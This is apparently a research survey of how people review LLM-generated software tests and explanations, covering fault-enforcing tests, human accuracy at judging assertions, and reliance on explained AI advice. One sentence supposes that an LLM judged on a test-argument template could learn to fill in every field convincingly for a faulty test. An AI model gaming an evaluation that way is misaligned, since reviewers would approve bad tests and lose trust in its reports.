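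A reason for a test may rest on the wording of a specification, an analogy with an earlier case, the test goal, customary practice, or a standard. Enoiu and Feldt adapt this classification from theories of legal interpretation. They also accept an experienced tester's suspicion about a weak area as a reason, as long as the tester writes it down.

The warrant is the general principle that allows a given kind of reason to support a given kind of claim. Suppose the reason for a session test is that the specification sets a limit of 30 minutes, so the test tries 29 and 31. This supports a claim about expiry because programmers often misplace a limit by one step, and a mistake would probably show at those values. The template has no field for the warrant, although Enoiu and Feldt say that every claim depends on one. The reviewer has to supply it. This is a problem because weak arguments often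 fail at the warrant. For example, "Somebody changed this function last week" may be a true reason for a test, but it supports a claim that the function still works only if the test exercises the part that changed.

Three kinds of evidence can support a generated test: the documents and code from which it derives, the oracle and the results of running the test, and records that link tests to requirements or measure coverage. Evidence is stronger if a reviewer can inspect it independently, reproduce it or trace it to a requirement. For example, a coverage report that identifies a branch no earlier test had reached is much stronger evidence than the statement "This test improves coverage."

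Regulated industries already use traceability records, which link each test to a requirement, and safety cases, which contain a structured argument that a whole system is safe enough. Enoiu and Feldt's template is for the level between these two, where a reviewer wants to know why a requirement needs this test and not another.

### Two tests for a reactor trip

Enoiu and Feldt illustrate the template with software that protects a nuclear reactor. The software issues a trip signal, which shuts the reactor down, if a monitored value leaves its safe range or certain faults occur. One test is based on a clear requirement, and the other explores a case the specification leaves unclear.

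| | Boundary test (`t_low`) | Exploratory test (`t_fault`) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored value | −56 | −54 |
| Module error, channel error | Both false | Both true |
| Expected output | Trip signal on | None given |
| Goal | Satisfy the requirement and detect faults at boundaries | Explore faults that arise when boundary values and fault flags interact |
| Claim | The controller trips when the temperature is below the threshold | The test explores whether the trip signal behaves correctly with several fault flags near the boundary |
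| Reason | The lower threshold is critical to safety and needs a test at the boundary | In a related project, trip logic with several active faults suggested unexpected behaviour near the boundary |
| Evidence | Requirement ID, specified inputs and output, execution logs | Defect history of the related project, lack of a specification for this combination, execution logs |

For the boundary test, the reviewer can look up the requirement, confirm that the controller should trip at −56, and check in the log that it did. The reviewer must look up the threshold because the argument doesn't state it, though the values in the two tests suggest it is around −55. If it were −50, a correct controller would still trip at −56 and the test would pass, but the test would no longer be at the boundary and its stated reason would be false. A reviewer who saw only the code and a passing result would have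 no reason to suspect this.

The warrant is that mistakes in a comparison, such as a wrong constant, tend to cause errors next to the threshold, so a controller that is right there is probably right at lower temperatures too. But the claim covers every temperature below the threshold, and the test covers only one. A broken controller that always trips would also pass. To rule that out, the team needs a second test just above the threshold, with no faults and no trip expected. All four template fields for `t_low` are properly filled in, so the reviewer finds this gap only by thinking of a faulty program that would pass the test.

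The exploratory test has a more serious gap, which is at least visible in its argument. The claim is about whether the signal "behaves correctly", but the test has no expected output and therefore no oracle. The logs record what the controller did with both fault flags on, but nobody has decided what it should do. Enoiu and Feldt list the missing specification as evidence. This is a sensible reason to run the test, but it can't help anyone judge the result.

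The reason rests on an analogy, so its strength depends on how similar the two projects are. A reviewer can read the defect history and check whether the systems share code or a supplier. Enoiu and Feldt point out that without the argument, `t_fault` could look like an arbitrary combination of inputs, and someone tidying the test suite might well delete it. The reviewer also learns from the argument that the test has exposed an open question, and can take that question to the engineers responsible for the specification.

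A generator that has to deliver a complete test may copy the expected output from what the controller currently does, which hides the question of what the correct output is. An empty field is therefore better for the reviewer than an expected value without a source.

An LLM that fills in the template may write the test first and the argument afterwards. Enoiu and Feldt suggest writing the goal, reason and claim first, but a reviewer can't tell from the finished form whether the LLM did so. The evidence field offers better protection because the reviewer can check it. If an LLM invents a defect history for a related project, the reviewer can discover this by asking for the defect reports.

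Enoiu and Feldt have not evaluated the template. They describe it as conceptual and incomplete, and acknowledge that an argument may be neither correct nor useful. They also intend to use it to assess AI assistants by the quality of their arguments. This carries some risk, since an LLM could learn to fill in every field convincingly for a faulty test. Testing whether the template helps would require an experiment where reviewers judge sound and faulty tests, some with arguments and some without. The nearest available evidence is a study Feldt also co-wrote, on a narrower kind of explanation.

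### Explaining boundaries to testers

A boundary is a point where a program's behaviour changes, such as the minimum length for a password. Testers check boundaries because faults tend to cluster there, but LLMs often miss them. According to *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), LLM-generated tests covered about 93% of Boolean boundary values, which a model can read directly from the source code. They covered only 35% of the null (missing) values they should have included, 39% of the empty values and 24% of the negative numbers.

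Programs can also search for boundaries by running the software. The method in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) looks for pairs of inputs that are close together but produce very different outputs. It scores each pair with a measure called the program derivative and groups similar pairs so that the tester sees few near-duplicates. The tester then decides which pairs should become tests. For each pair, the tester sees the two inputs and their outputs, and has to work out why the outputs differ and whether they should.

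In *Understanding on the Edge*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) studied whether an LLM could supply that explanation. They used five boundary pairs for each of four small functions, which check an email address, convert a number of bytes into a readable size, create a calendar date, and calculate body mass index (BMI). ChatGPT helped generate the email pairs, and the others came from a search program. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then explained each of the 20 pairs in at most 150 characters. It received the pair and a short description of the function, but not the source code.

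In one pair of inputs, the function accepts `a.b@example.com` and rejects the same address with two dots between the letters. GPT-4.1 explained that consecutive dots make the address invalid and cited RFC-5322, an email standard. The explanation is good for its length because it identifies the difference that matters and gives the tester a document to check.

Twenty-seven software professionals took part, 14 practitioners and 13 researchers, with a median of ten years' experience. Six of them left the survey incomplete. Akbarova and colleagues didn't reveal that an LLM had written the explanations, because knowing this might have lowered the ratings. Participants gave each explanation a score from 1 to 5 for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness. The averages were:

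| Function | Clarity | Correctness | Completeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Byte count | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Date | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| BMI | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

Of the ratings, 63.5% were positive (4 or 5), 17% were negative (1 or 2) and the rest were neutral. Ten participants said they would consider using a test generator with such explanations, two said they wouldn't, and the others answered "maybe".

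### A false explanation and its ratings

One of the 20 explanations was false. Given the years 199 and 200 with the same month and day, the date function returned "0199-08-05" and "0200-08-05". GPT-4.1 wrote that the year field changes from three digits to four, but it has four digits in both outputs, which participants could see printed with the explanation. The explanation even mentioned zero-padding, the addition of leading zeros to a number, which is why the number of digits doesn't change.

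The mistake probably began with the choice of the pair. When the year rises from 199 to 200, three characters of the output change at once, which may be why the search program gave the pair a high score. But this change is of no interest to a tester. GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation of a boundary, as its prompt instructed, but it had no part in choosing the pair and no access to the score, so it couldn't report the real reason for the choice.

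Participants gave this explanation a median of 2 for usefulness and 3 for correctness. Akbarova and colleagues treat the low ratings as a sign of how quickly a factual error undermines trust, and some participants did point out the error in their comments. However, a median of 3 for correctness means that at least half of those who rated the explanation chose "neither agree nor disagree" or a more favourable answer when asked whether a false statement was correct, even though they could have found the error by counting the digits in two dates. The average correctness rating was also only slightly lower for the date function (3.6) than for the BMI function (3.7), which had no comparable error.

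The study included only one such error, so it can't show how often people catch them. Akbarova and colleagues set out to measure what people thought of the explanations, and such opinions can mislead. In a controlled experiment, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues found that poor comments on assertions made programmers more confident without making them more accurate. The survey also didn't include boundary pairs without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations improved anyone's understanding.

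The sample is another weakness. Akbarova and colleagues recruited through their own professional contacts, by email and LinkedIn, and asked those contacts to pass the survey on. People who know researchers in boundary testing, and who volunteer for a survey that took 65 minutes on average, may be more sympathetic to the idea than testers in general. Seventeen of the 27 participants had little or no familiarity with boundary value analysis, so Akbarova and colleagues suggest that they may instead have rated the explanations favourably because they were impressed that a tool could find boundaries at all.

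Conversely, some participants objected to the pairs themselves, for example to a BMI calculation for someone 20 centimetres tall, and may have marked down a reasonable explanation because the case was unrealistic. The 63.5% is a rating of the boundary and explanation together. It supports the modest conclusion that many professionals find short explanations of this kind acceptable for small functions.

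The interviews with six of the participants, three practitioners and three researchers, are more informative about how explanations might help or harm. One had been unaware of certain errors specific to the function's subject and said that looking at the boundary alone was not enough. Another worried that testers might look only at what the explanation covers and stop drawing their own conclusions. Both may well be right, since the testers who most need an explanation are also the least able to notice what it leaves out.

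### Seven requirements for explanation tools

From the survey comments and interviews, Akbarova and colleagues derived seven requirements for tools that explain boundaries.

- Adaptive detail. An expert gets a short summary, while a beginner can expand it to find out that the "local part" of an email address is the part before the @ sign.
- Authoritative references. Technical terms link to a standard, a formula or the relevant source code, so that the tester can check them.
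- Explicit structure. Every explanation follows the same order: the valid side of the boundary, the invalid side, the inputs and outputs, the justification and a link.
- Several examples around the boundary. At least one further pair on each side shows how the behaviour develops. For the false explanation, adding the years 198 and 201 would have given four dates, all with four-digit years, and made the supposed change harder to believe.
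- Contextual justification. The tool states the assumptions behind a boundary, and might let the user drop one and generate a new explanation. Some participants insisted that a year can't be negative, but the functions were written in Julia, a programming language that allows negative years. A stated assumption would have shown them where they disagreed.
- Live conversation. The tester can question part of an explanation, for instance by asking why a year below zero should be invalid.
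- Integration with existing tools. Explanations appear where testers already work, such as in the code editor or beside a failed test, with optional diagrams of the input space.

These requirements are based on what participants wanted and how the researchers interpreted it. Nobody has tested whether they lead to better decisions. The case is stronger for references, further examples and stated assumptions, because they all give the tester something to check. A familiar structure and a convenient place on the screen make explanations easier to read, whether they are true or false. Conversation could help a tester obtain another input to run, or the same model might simply defend its original mistake more fluently. An explanation that met all seven requirements would also be much longer than 150 characters.

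In a first attempt to apply the list, Akbarova and colleagues removed the character limit and added some of the requirements to the prompt, keeping the same model. One of the new explanations covered an error in the byte-count function that had puzzled participants. As the input increases one byte at a time, the function returns "999.9EB", then "1000.0EB", and then an internal error. (EB stands for exabyte, a billion billion bytes.) The explanation gives these results in order and states the assumption that the function's list of units ends at exabytes. It then attributes the error to the attempt to use a larger unit that isn't in the list.

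Akbarova and colleagues judged this an improvement, though they didn't ask participants to rate it. It is easier to follow, but it contradicts itself. GPT-4.1 wrote that the available units can't represent 1000 exabytes, while its second example shows the function returning exactly that. A tester can notice the contradiction because the explanation includes examples to compare with the text. The explanation also presents the failure as a natural limit of the function. The tester has to decide whether a program should respond to a very large number with an internal error, and many would report it as a bug.

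## What programmers catch and miss when they review generated tests

The byte-count function's code shows what it does with a very large number, but not what it should do. Testers call the difficulty of determining the correct behavior the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate it with a function that checks for leap years. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not.

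Suppose a programmer writes a leap-year function but forgets the exception for century years, so it returns `True` for 1900. A generator that takes its expected values from the code will write `assert is_leap_year(1900) == True`. This test passes, and it will fail only when somebody corrects the function. A generator that works from the leap-year rule will write `False` instead, and the test will fail, exposing the bug. The two assertions differ by one word, and neither shows where its expected value came from.

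Mughal and Bilal classify oracles by their source of authority, meaning what someone would cite to defend a verdict. This could be a written specification, the current code, an earlier version, a separate program, a person's criteria, or only what a model learned in training. A crash can also serve as evidence of a fault. In just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, the oracle relied on no specification. Such oracles can be used to test undocumented code, but a reviewer who doubts the expected value has little to check it against.

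### What a model does with faulty code

LLMs can infer a function's purpose from its name and comments, but this does not reliably prevent the problem. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) tested four models on code from 24 Java projects and found that the models tended to capture what the code did rather than what its developers intended. Meaningful names helped, but accuracy was below 50% in some conditions, and the researchers concluded that a person must inspect every oracle an LLM suggests.

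Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much harm the faulty code does. Five LLMs each wrote ten solutions to every task in three collections of Python problems. The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests, and selected the hardest remaining fault for each task. LLMs then wrote tests for these solutions. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one.

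A model's tests detected 25% of the faults when it wrote them from the task description in a fresh session, but only about 14% when it wrote them after the faulty code in the same conversation. Programmers who ask a coding assistant for a function and then for its tests are using the less effective method.

The tests covered at least 95% of the code's lines on average in both arrangements, so coverage doesn't explain the difference. Konstantinou and colleagues also recorded how often a test triggered a fault, meaning that the faulty and correct programs gave different outputs for the test's input. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. This suggests that tests written with access to the code often triggered the fault but asserted the wrong value.

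Models that received both the specification and the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more than models that received the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models. In separate sessions, adding the code to the specification lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a test follows the specification just because the model had access to it. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to check its own tests, left detection 13.4 points below that of tests written from the specification alone.

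Even the better arrangement missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had deliberately chosen faults that were hard to expose, and the faults came from code that LLMs had written. A model that misinterprets a task when writing the code may well misinterpret it again when writing the tests.

*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) reports an experiment in which two older LLMs replaced the assertions removed from tests that exposed 36 real Java bugs. When the models saw the whole faulty class (the unit of code containing the bug), their assertions distinguished the buggy version from the fixed one in 54% of cases, compared with 41% when they saw only the test. However, 76% of the assertions written with the class compiled, compared with 49% of those written without it. If the accuracy figures count assertions that didn't compile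 as failures, as they appear to, about 70% of the compiling assertions were right with the class and 83% without it. Seeing the code may therefore have helped the models write valid Java more than it helped them work out the right answer. The models also started from inputs already known to trigger the bug, which a tester normally has to find.

### Faults that tests protect

A test that passes on faulty code and fails on correct code is worse than no test, because it makes the fault look intended. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) calls such tests "misguided". *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* calls them "fault-enforcing" and follows them through the histories of three widely used Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas.

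The researchers took 145 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and inserted small artificial faults into the new code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could expose. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then wrote tests for the changed lines without seeing the correct version. The researchers ran each test on both the correct and the faulty version.

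| Kind of test | On faulty code | On correct code | Share, by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.4–4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 8.4–16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 41.4–69.5% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9–37.0% |

In one example from SciPy, the fault reversed a check for a missing component. The generated test asserted that an ordinary call with default settings raises an error. A reviewer who knows the library would probably find this strange, but the test passed.

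The usual way of generating tests partly causes the imbalance. Most generators accept a test only if it passes on the current code, and they repair or discard the rest. When the code is faulty, this rule removes the tests that reveal the fault. The researchers could count fault-revealing tests only because they kept some failing tests that a normal tool would have discarded.

Later work on the projects rarely exposed the mistake. The researchers followed 2,480 faults, each paired with a test that enforced it, through later pull requests. At the end, 83–91% of the tests, depending on the project, still enforced their fault. Most of the others dropped out because somebody had rewritten the faulty code. The developers' own tests eventually caught the fault in 36% of SciPy pairs, but only 6% of Qiskit pairs and 8% of pandas pairs. In a deliberately severe simulation, where faults from many pull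 requests accumulated in one codebase, generated tests still enforced 83–92% of the faults at the end.

Artificial faults are often cruder than real ones, and the study used one small model, so the percentages may not apply to other projects. But if later development so rarely corrects a bad test, the person who approves it may be the last one with a good chance of noticing the mistake. The researchers advise reviewers to check expected values against the specification or the pull request description, not the program's current output.

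### An experiment with 86 programmers

People were already poor at judging generated tests before LLMs wrote them. *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (Honfi, 2017) describes an experiment in which 54 graduate students each judged 15 tests from IntelliTest, a Microsoft tool that copies expected values from the code. They worked in an ordinary development environment, with comments as the specification. The median student misjudged 33% of the tests that contained a fault and 25% of the correct ones. Only two students judged all 15 correctly.

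Kaufman and Murali ran a larger experiment on assertions written by LLMs. Their 86 participants could all read Python, and two thirds were professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and a proposed assertion. They judged whether the assertion was correct and how completely it captured the function's behaviour, and rated their confidence. They were told to assume that the function itself worked, which made the task easier than real review, where the code may be wrong too.

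The researchers used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. An assertion was incorrect if it failed on at least one right result, and correct otherwise. Each assertion appeared in five versions, four with different comments and one with no comment, for a total of 260 items.

One function takes two lists and returns their common elements, sorted and without duplicates. With the variables renamed, its correct assertion is:

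```
assert (all(x in first and x in second for x in result)
        and result == sorted(set(result)))
```

This requires every returned element to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted and free of duplicates. The incorrect assertion is:

```
assert result == sorted(
    [x for x in first if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The test lists the elements of `first` that also occur in `second` and occur exactly once in the result, then checks that the sorted list equals the result. If `first` is [1, 1, 2] and `second` is [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the test fails because its list is [1, 1].

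| Element of `first` | Is it in `second`? | Times in the result | Does the assertion keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | No | 0 | No |

The assertion builds [1, 1], which doesn't equal the correct answer, [1], so it wrongly fails. The condition `result.count(x) == 1` looks like a check for duplicates, but it counts elements of the result and leaves the duplicates from `first` in place. The assertion passes on both worked examples in the function's description because neither has a duplicate in its first list, so a programmer who tried only those examples would have missed the error.

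For one function, 92% of participants who saw the correct assertion judged it correctly, compared with 10% of those who saw the incorrect one. This was the largest gap for any function in the study. For a function about close numbers, 77% recognised the correct assertion and 18% the incorrect one. The pattern was reversed for a function that matches parentheses, where 82% caught the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one. Each percentage is based on roughly 14 answers, so these figures are better as illustrations than as estimates.

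A correct assertion in this experiment could still be a weak test. For example, a broken function that always returned an empty list would pass the correct assertion about common elements, because an empty list has no wrong elements, no duplicates and nothing out of order. Kaufman and Murali argue that participants sensed such gaps intuitively, because their ratings of completeness correlated with the number of bugs an assertion could detect. But the correlation was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement, which is too weak to rely on when approving a particular test.

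### Accuracy, confidence and time

Over all the functions, participants were much better at recognising correct assertions than incorrect ones.

| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants judged them correctly | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when the judgement was right | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when the judgement was wrong | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

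Participants caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones. Their average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the assertion was correct or not and whether they were right or wrong, so a team leader couldn't have found the bad approvals by asking reviewers how sure they were. Experience with programming, Python, assertions or LLMs didn't predict accuracy either.

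To explain the gap, Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI system proposes, and that it may be harder to find a fault than to confirm that there is none. The signal detection formulas from the beginning can separate an inclination to approve from an inability to tell right from wrong. The pooled results give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.62 and a criterion (c) of about 0.33. Someone with the same sensitivity but no inclination either way would judge about 62% of each kind correctly. The inclination to approve can therefore account for the gap between 74% and 49%, but a reviewer without it would still be wrong more than a third of the time. Telling programmers to be more suspicious would mostly replace wrong approvals with wrong rejections.

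### What the comments changed

The comments varied in how closely they matched the assertion. For the correct assertion about common elements, they were roughly as follows.

| Type of comment | What it told the participant |
|---|---|
| Exact | Every returned element is in both lists, and the result is sorted and has no duplicates |
| Over-specified | The same, and each element also appears exactly once in both lists |
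| Under-specified | Every returned element is in both lists, and the result is sorted |
| Incorrect | The result contains all the elements common to both lists |
| None | Nothing |

The under-specified comment leaves out the ban on duplicates. The incorrect comment leaves out both that ban and the sorting requirement, and adds a requirement that no common element is missing, which the assertion doesn't check.

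Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no comment, although Kaufman and Murali had predicted before collecting the data that comments would help, depending on their quality. Participants averaged 94 seconds per answer without a comment and 105 to 115 seconds with one.

Under-specified comments did some harm. Accuracy was significantly lower with them than with exact comments (the odds of a right judgement were 0.58 times as high, p = 0.037), and confidence was significantly higher than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99, p = 0.005). Accuracy was also lower than with no comment (54.3% against 62.7%), but Kaufman and Murali describe that difference only as anecdotal.

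The finding on confidence is the firmer of the two. The researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and a p-value of 0.037 could easily lose its significance if they had. Good comments may still help, since with about 140 answers for each type of comment, the experiment could have missed an improvement of several percentage points.

### How programmers reason about an assertion

To find out why people missed the faults, Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five functions each, three with incorrect assertions and two with correct ones. All the assertions had exact comments. The researchers identified five strategies, which participants often combined.

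- Clause comparison: matching each requirement in the function's description with a part of the assertion. One participant noticed in this way that an assertion never checked that the numbers were integers.
- Logic walk-through: following the data through the assertion step by step.
- Positive examples: working through a case in which the assertion passes.
- Negative examples: working through a case in which it fails.
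- Intuition: judging that the assertion looks right or wrong without checking it systematically.

Clause comparison worked well when the assertion followed the description closely, but programmers using it would tend to approve the incorrect assertion about common elements. The description requires common elements, in order, without duplicates. The assertion contains `x in second`, `sorted` and a count that must equal 1, so every requirement seems to be covered, but the fault is in how these parts work together.

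A negative example would expose the fault, but participants used such examples mainly to confirm doubts they already had. They judged an assertion incorrect in 29 of the 50 cases and gave a negative example in 18 of these. They only occasionally tried to break an assertion that seemed right. This fits the main experiment, where programmers who accepted an incorrect assertion took 26 seconds less than those who caught it.

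Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. This doesn't prove that intuition caused the mistakes, because people may fall back on it when an assertion is too difficult to work through.

In the main experiment, participants were better at judging assertions that checked a type or an arithmetic equality. They did somewhat worse with assertions of the form "if this, then that", such as the one about close numbers, though this result was only borderline significant.

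### The effect on 1,000 assertions

To illustrate, suppose a generator writes 1,000 assertions, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers judge them as accurately as the participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment did.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right assertions | 666 | 234 | 900 |
| Wrong assertions | 51 | 49 | 100 |
| Total | 717 | 283 | 1,000 |

Review lowers the share of wrong assertions from 10% to about 7% (51 of the 717 accepted). At the experiment's average speeds, it would take about 29 hours, and 83% of the rejected assertions would be right, or almost five for each wrong one caught. This could still be worthwhile if a lost assertion takes a few seconds to regenerate and a wrong one may hide a fault for months, but it would not leave the team with a clean set of tests.

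The catch rate might differ considerably in practice. Half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong, and reviewers may search less carefully when only one in ten is wrong. The functions were short and self-contained, and the participants came from American universities and software companies. Kaufman and Murali expect longer code to make the problem worse, which seems likely.

The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, now several generations old. Kaufman and Murali argue that this matters little because they were studying people, not models. Their argument is only partly convincing, because newer models may make fewer but subtler mistakes, or may write clearer assertions. The researchers also removed trivial or very long assertions and purely syntactic errors, which left the programmers with plausible faults to review. A reviewer would probably catch a larger share of the faults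 in an unfiltered sample.

### Reviewing examples instead of rules

An earlier user study, *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), had a more encouraging result. It introduced TiCoder, a system that uses small tests to find out what a programmer wants. Suppose the programmer asks for a function that recognises lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The LLM writes several candidate programs and several tests, and the system runs every test on every candidate. Before showing any code, it asks the programmer whether the function should return True for `aa_bb_cc`. If the programmer says no, it discards the candidates that return True for that text, and may then ask about `aa_bb`.

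To choose its questions, the system gives each test a score:

score = smaller of (candidates that pass, candidates that fail) / larger of the two

If five of ten candidates pass, the score is 1, and either answer eliminates half of them. If nine pass, the score is 0.11. After the last question, the programmer receives the approved tests and a ranked list of the candidates that agree with the answers.

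Fakhoury and colleagues compared two versions of this method, called TiCoder, with ordinary AI assistance in a study of 15 programmers. Those who used TiCoder were significantly more likely to judge the generated code correctly and reported significantly less mental effort. The researchers also ran a larger simulation that used a correct reference program to answer up to five questions in the programmer's place. The share of tasks for which the system's first suggestion was right rose by about 46 percentage points on average. A real programmer would sometimes answer wrongly, and a single wrong answer can eliminate the correct candidate.

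To reject an assertion in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers had to find a case in which a general rule fails. In the TiCoder experiment, the tool supplied the case and programmers only had to give the right answer. A similar tool for assertions could have programmers judge whether the function should return [1] for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. Anyone who said yes would have refuted the incorrect assertion without having to analyse it. Kaufman and Murali didn't test this, but it would help because their participants seldom looked for counterexamples to assertions that seemed right.

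A concrete test case helps only if the reviewer knows the correct output. Honfi's students also judged tests with specific inputs and outputs, and they still misjudged many of them because the code dealt with permutations and digital currency. TiCoder can also miss a mistake that every candidate shares. All the candidates give the same wrong output, so TiCoder scores a test that would expose the mistake at zero and puts it at the bottom of its list of questions.

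## What explanations do to human judgement in medicine, fact-checking and other decisions

Exact comments did not make programmers better at judging assertions. Explanations might help more outside software, where people can often judge a diagnosis or a news claim without following logic step by step. Researchers have tested this on X-rays, beer reviews, law-school questions, used-car prices and disputed claims. They have often found that explanations make people more willing to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong.

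### A first answer, advice and a final answer

To find out whether the AI caused a mistake, researchers ask a person for a first answer, show them the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this method.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for such experiments in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas, which in words are:

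relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

In an invented example, three people judge whether 100 claims are true or false. All three give the same first answers, 65 of which are right, and then receive the same advice, which is right for 75 claims. The first answer and the advice are both right for 50 claims and both wrong for 10. Only the advice is right for 25 claims, and only the first answer is right for 15. One person always follows the advice, one decides case by case whether to follow it, and one never changes an answer.

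| | Always follows | Weighs each case | Never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agree with the AI | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| First answers changed | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Final answers that are right | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| RAIR | 100% (25 of 25) | 60% (15 of 25) | 0% |
| RSR | 0% | 67% (10 of 15) | 100% (15 of 15) |

The first two people are equally accurate, but only the second adds any judgement to the AI's. If the AI became less accurate, the first person's accuracy would fall by the same amount. Rates of agreement and of changed answers don't show this difference either, because they count changes for the worse and changes for the better alike.

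RAIR and RSR can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that included examples, explanations that only showed which features mattered, and no explanation. Examples raised RAIR by 0.3 to 32.9% compared with feature-based explanations (99% confidence interval), but lowered RSR by 1.0 to 24.6% compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval). The effects could be tiny or large, but people who saw examples seem to have accepted more good corrections and more bad ones. Measuring only accuracy might have shown little change.

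Both measures leave out cases where the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong, which make up 60 of the 100 claims in the example. Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour being measured, because it makes people think about the case before they see the advice. In ordinary work, people usually see the AI's output straight away, so these experiments may underestimate how often reviewers follow wrong advice.

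### Why the early results looked better

Early experiments appeared to show that explanations worked, because people who saw explained advice were more accurate than people without any. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with this evidence. In the studies they examined, the AI was more accurate than the people, and it was also more accurate than the people with its help. Three of their examples are:

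| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting hypoxaemia, a lack of oxygen in the blood (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

AUC is the probability that a patient who develops the condition receives a higher risk estimate than one who doesn't, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In each case, people could have improved their results by deferring to the AI more often, so the improvement doesn't show that the explanations helped them notice its errors.

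Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some participants worked alone, and some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted passage for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

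When people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% when they worked alone and 84% for the AI alone. People with this help also outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in the other two tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, which was 88% on the beer reviews when people also saw highlights for the AI's preferred answer.

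The average combined two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but for beer reviews and LSAT questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. The LSAT result makes sense because one of the researchers had written a plausible argument for every option, including the wrong ones, so the AI's mistakes came with arguments in the same confident tone as its correct answers.

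Book reviews were an exception, in that explanations improved accuracy by 5% compared with showing confidence alone when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes without help, and may have learned to discount the AI after seeing several. Participants found out after every answer whether they had been right, which reviewers of real decisions rarely do.

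*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed over 100 experiments and more than 300 measured effects. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. These results are about combining people and AI in general, not about explanations specifically. Comparison with the better of the two is also a demanding standard. A hospital that would never let an AI diagnose alone may care more about whether its doctors do better with the AI than without it.

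### Used-car prices

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that separates right advice from wrong. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, whether the prices in 16 online advertisements were reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had decided the correct answers. Advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was right for 75% of the advertisements.

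Each participant saw one of four displays. The first showed only the overall advice. The second added two separate assessments by the same model, one based on the photographs and the other on details such as mileage and age. The third gave the overall advice with a written explanation, and the fourth gave the overall advice and both assessments, each with an explanation.

| Display | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Right decisions overall |
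|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues call the last column "appropriate reliance". Explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw only the overall advice, and by 3.8 points when they also saw the separate assessments. The combined effect was statistically significant in the planned one-sided test (p = 0.025).

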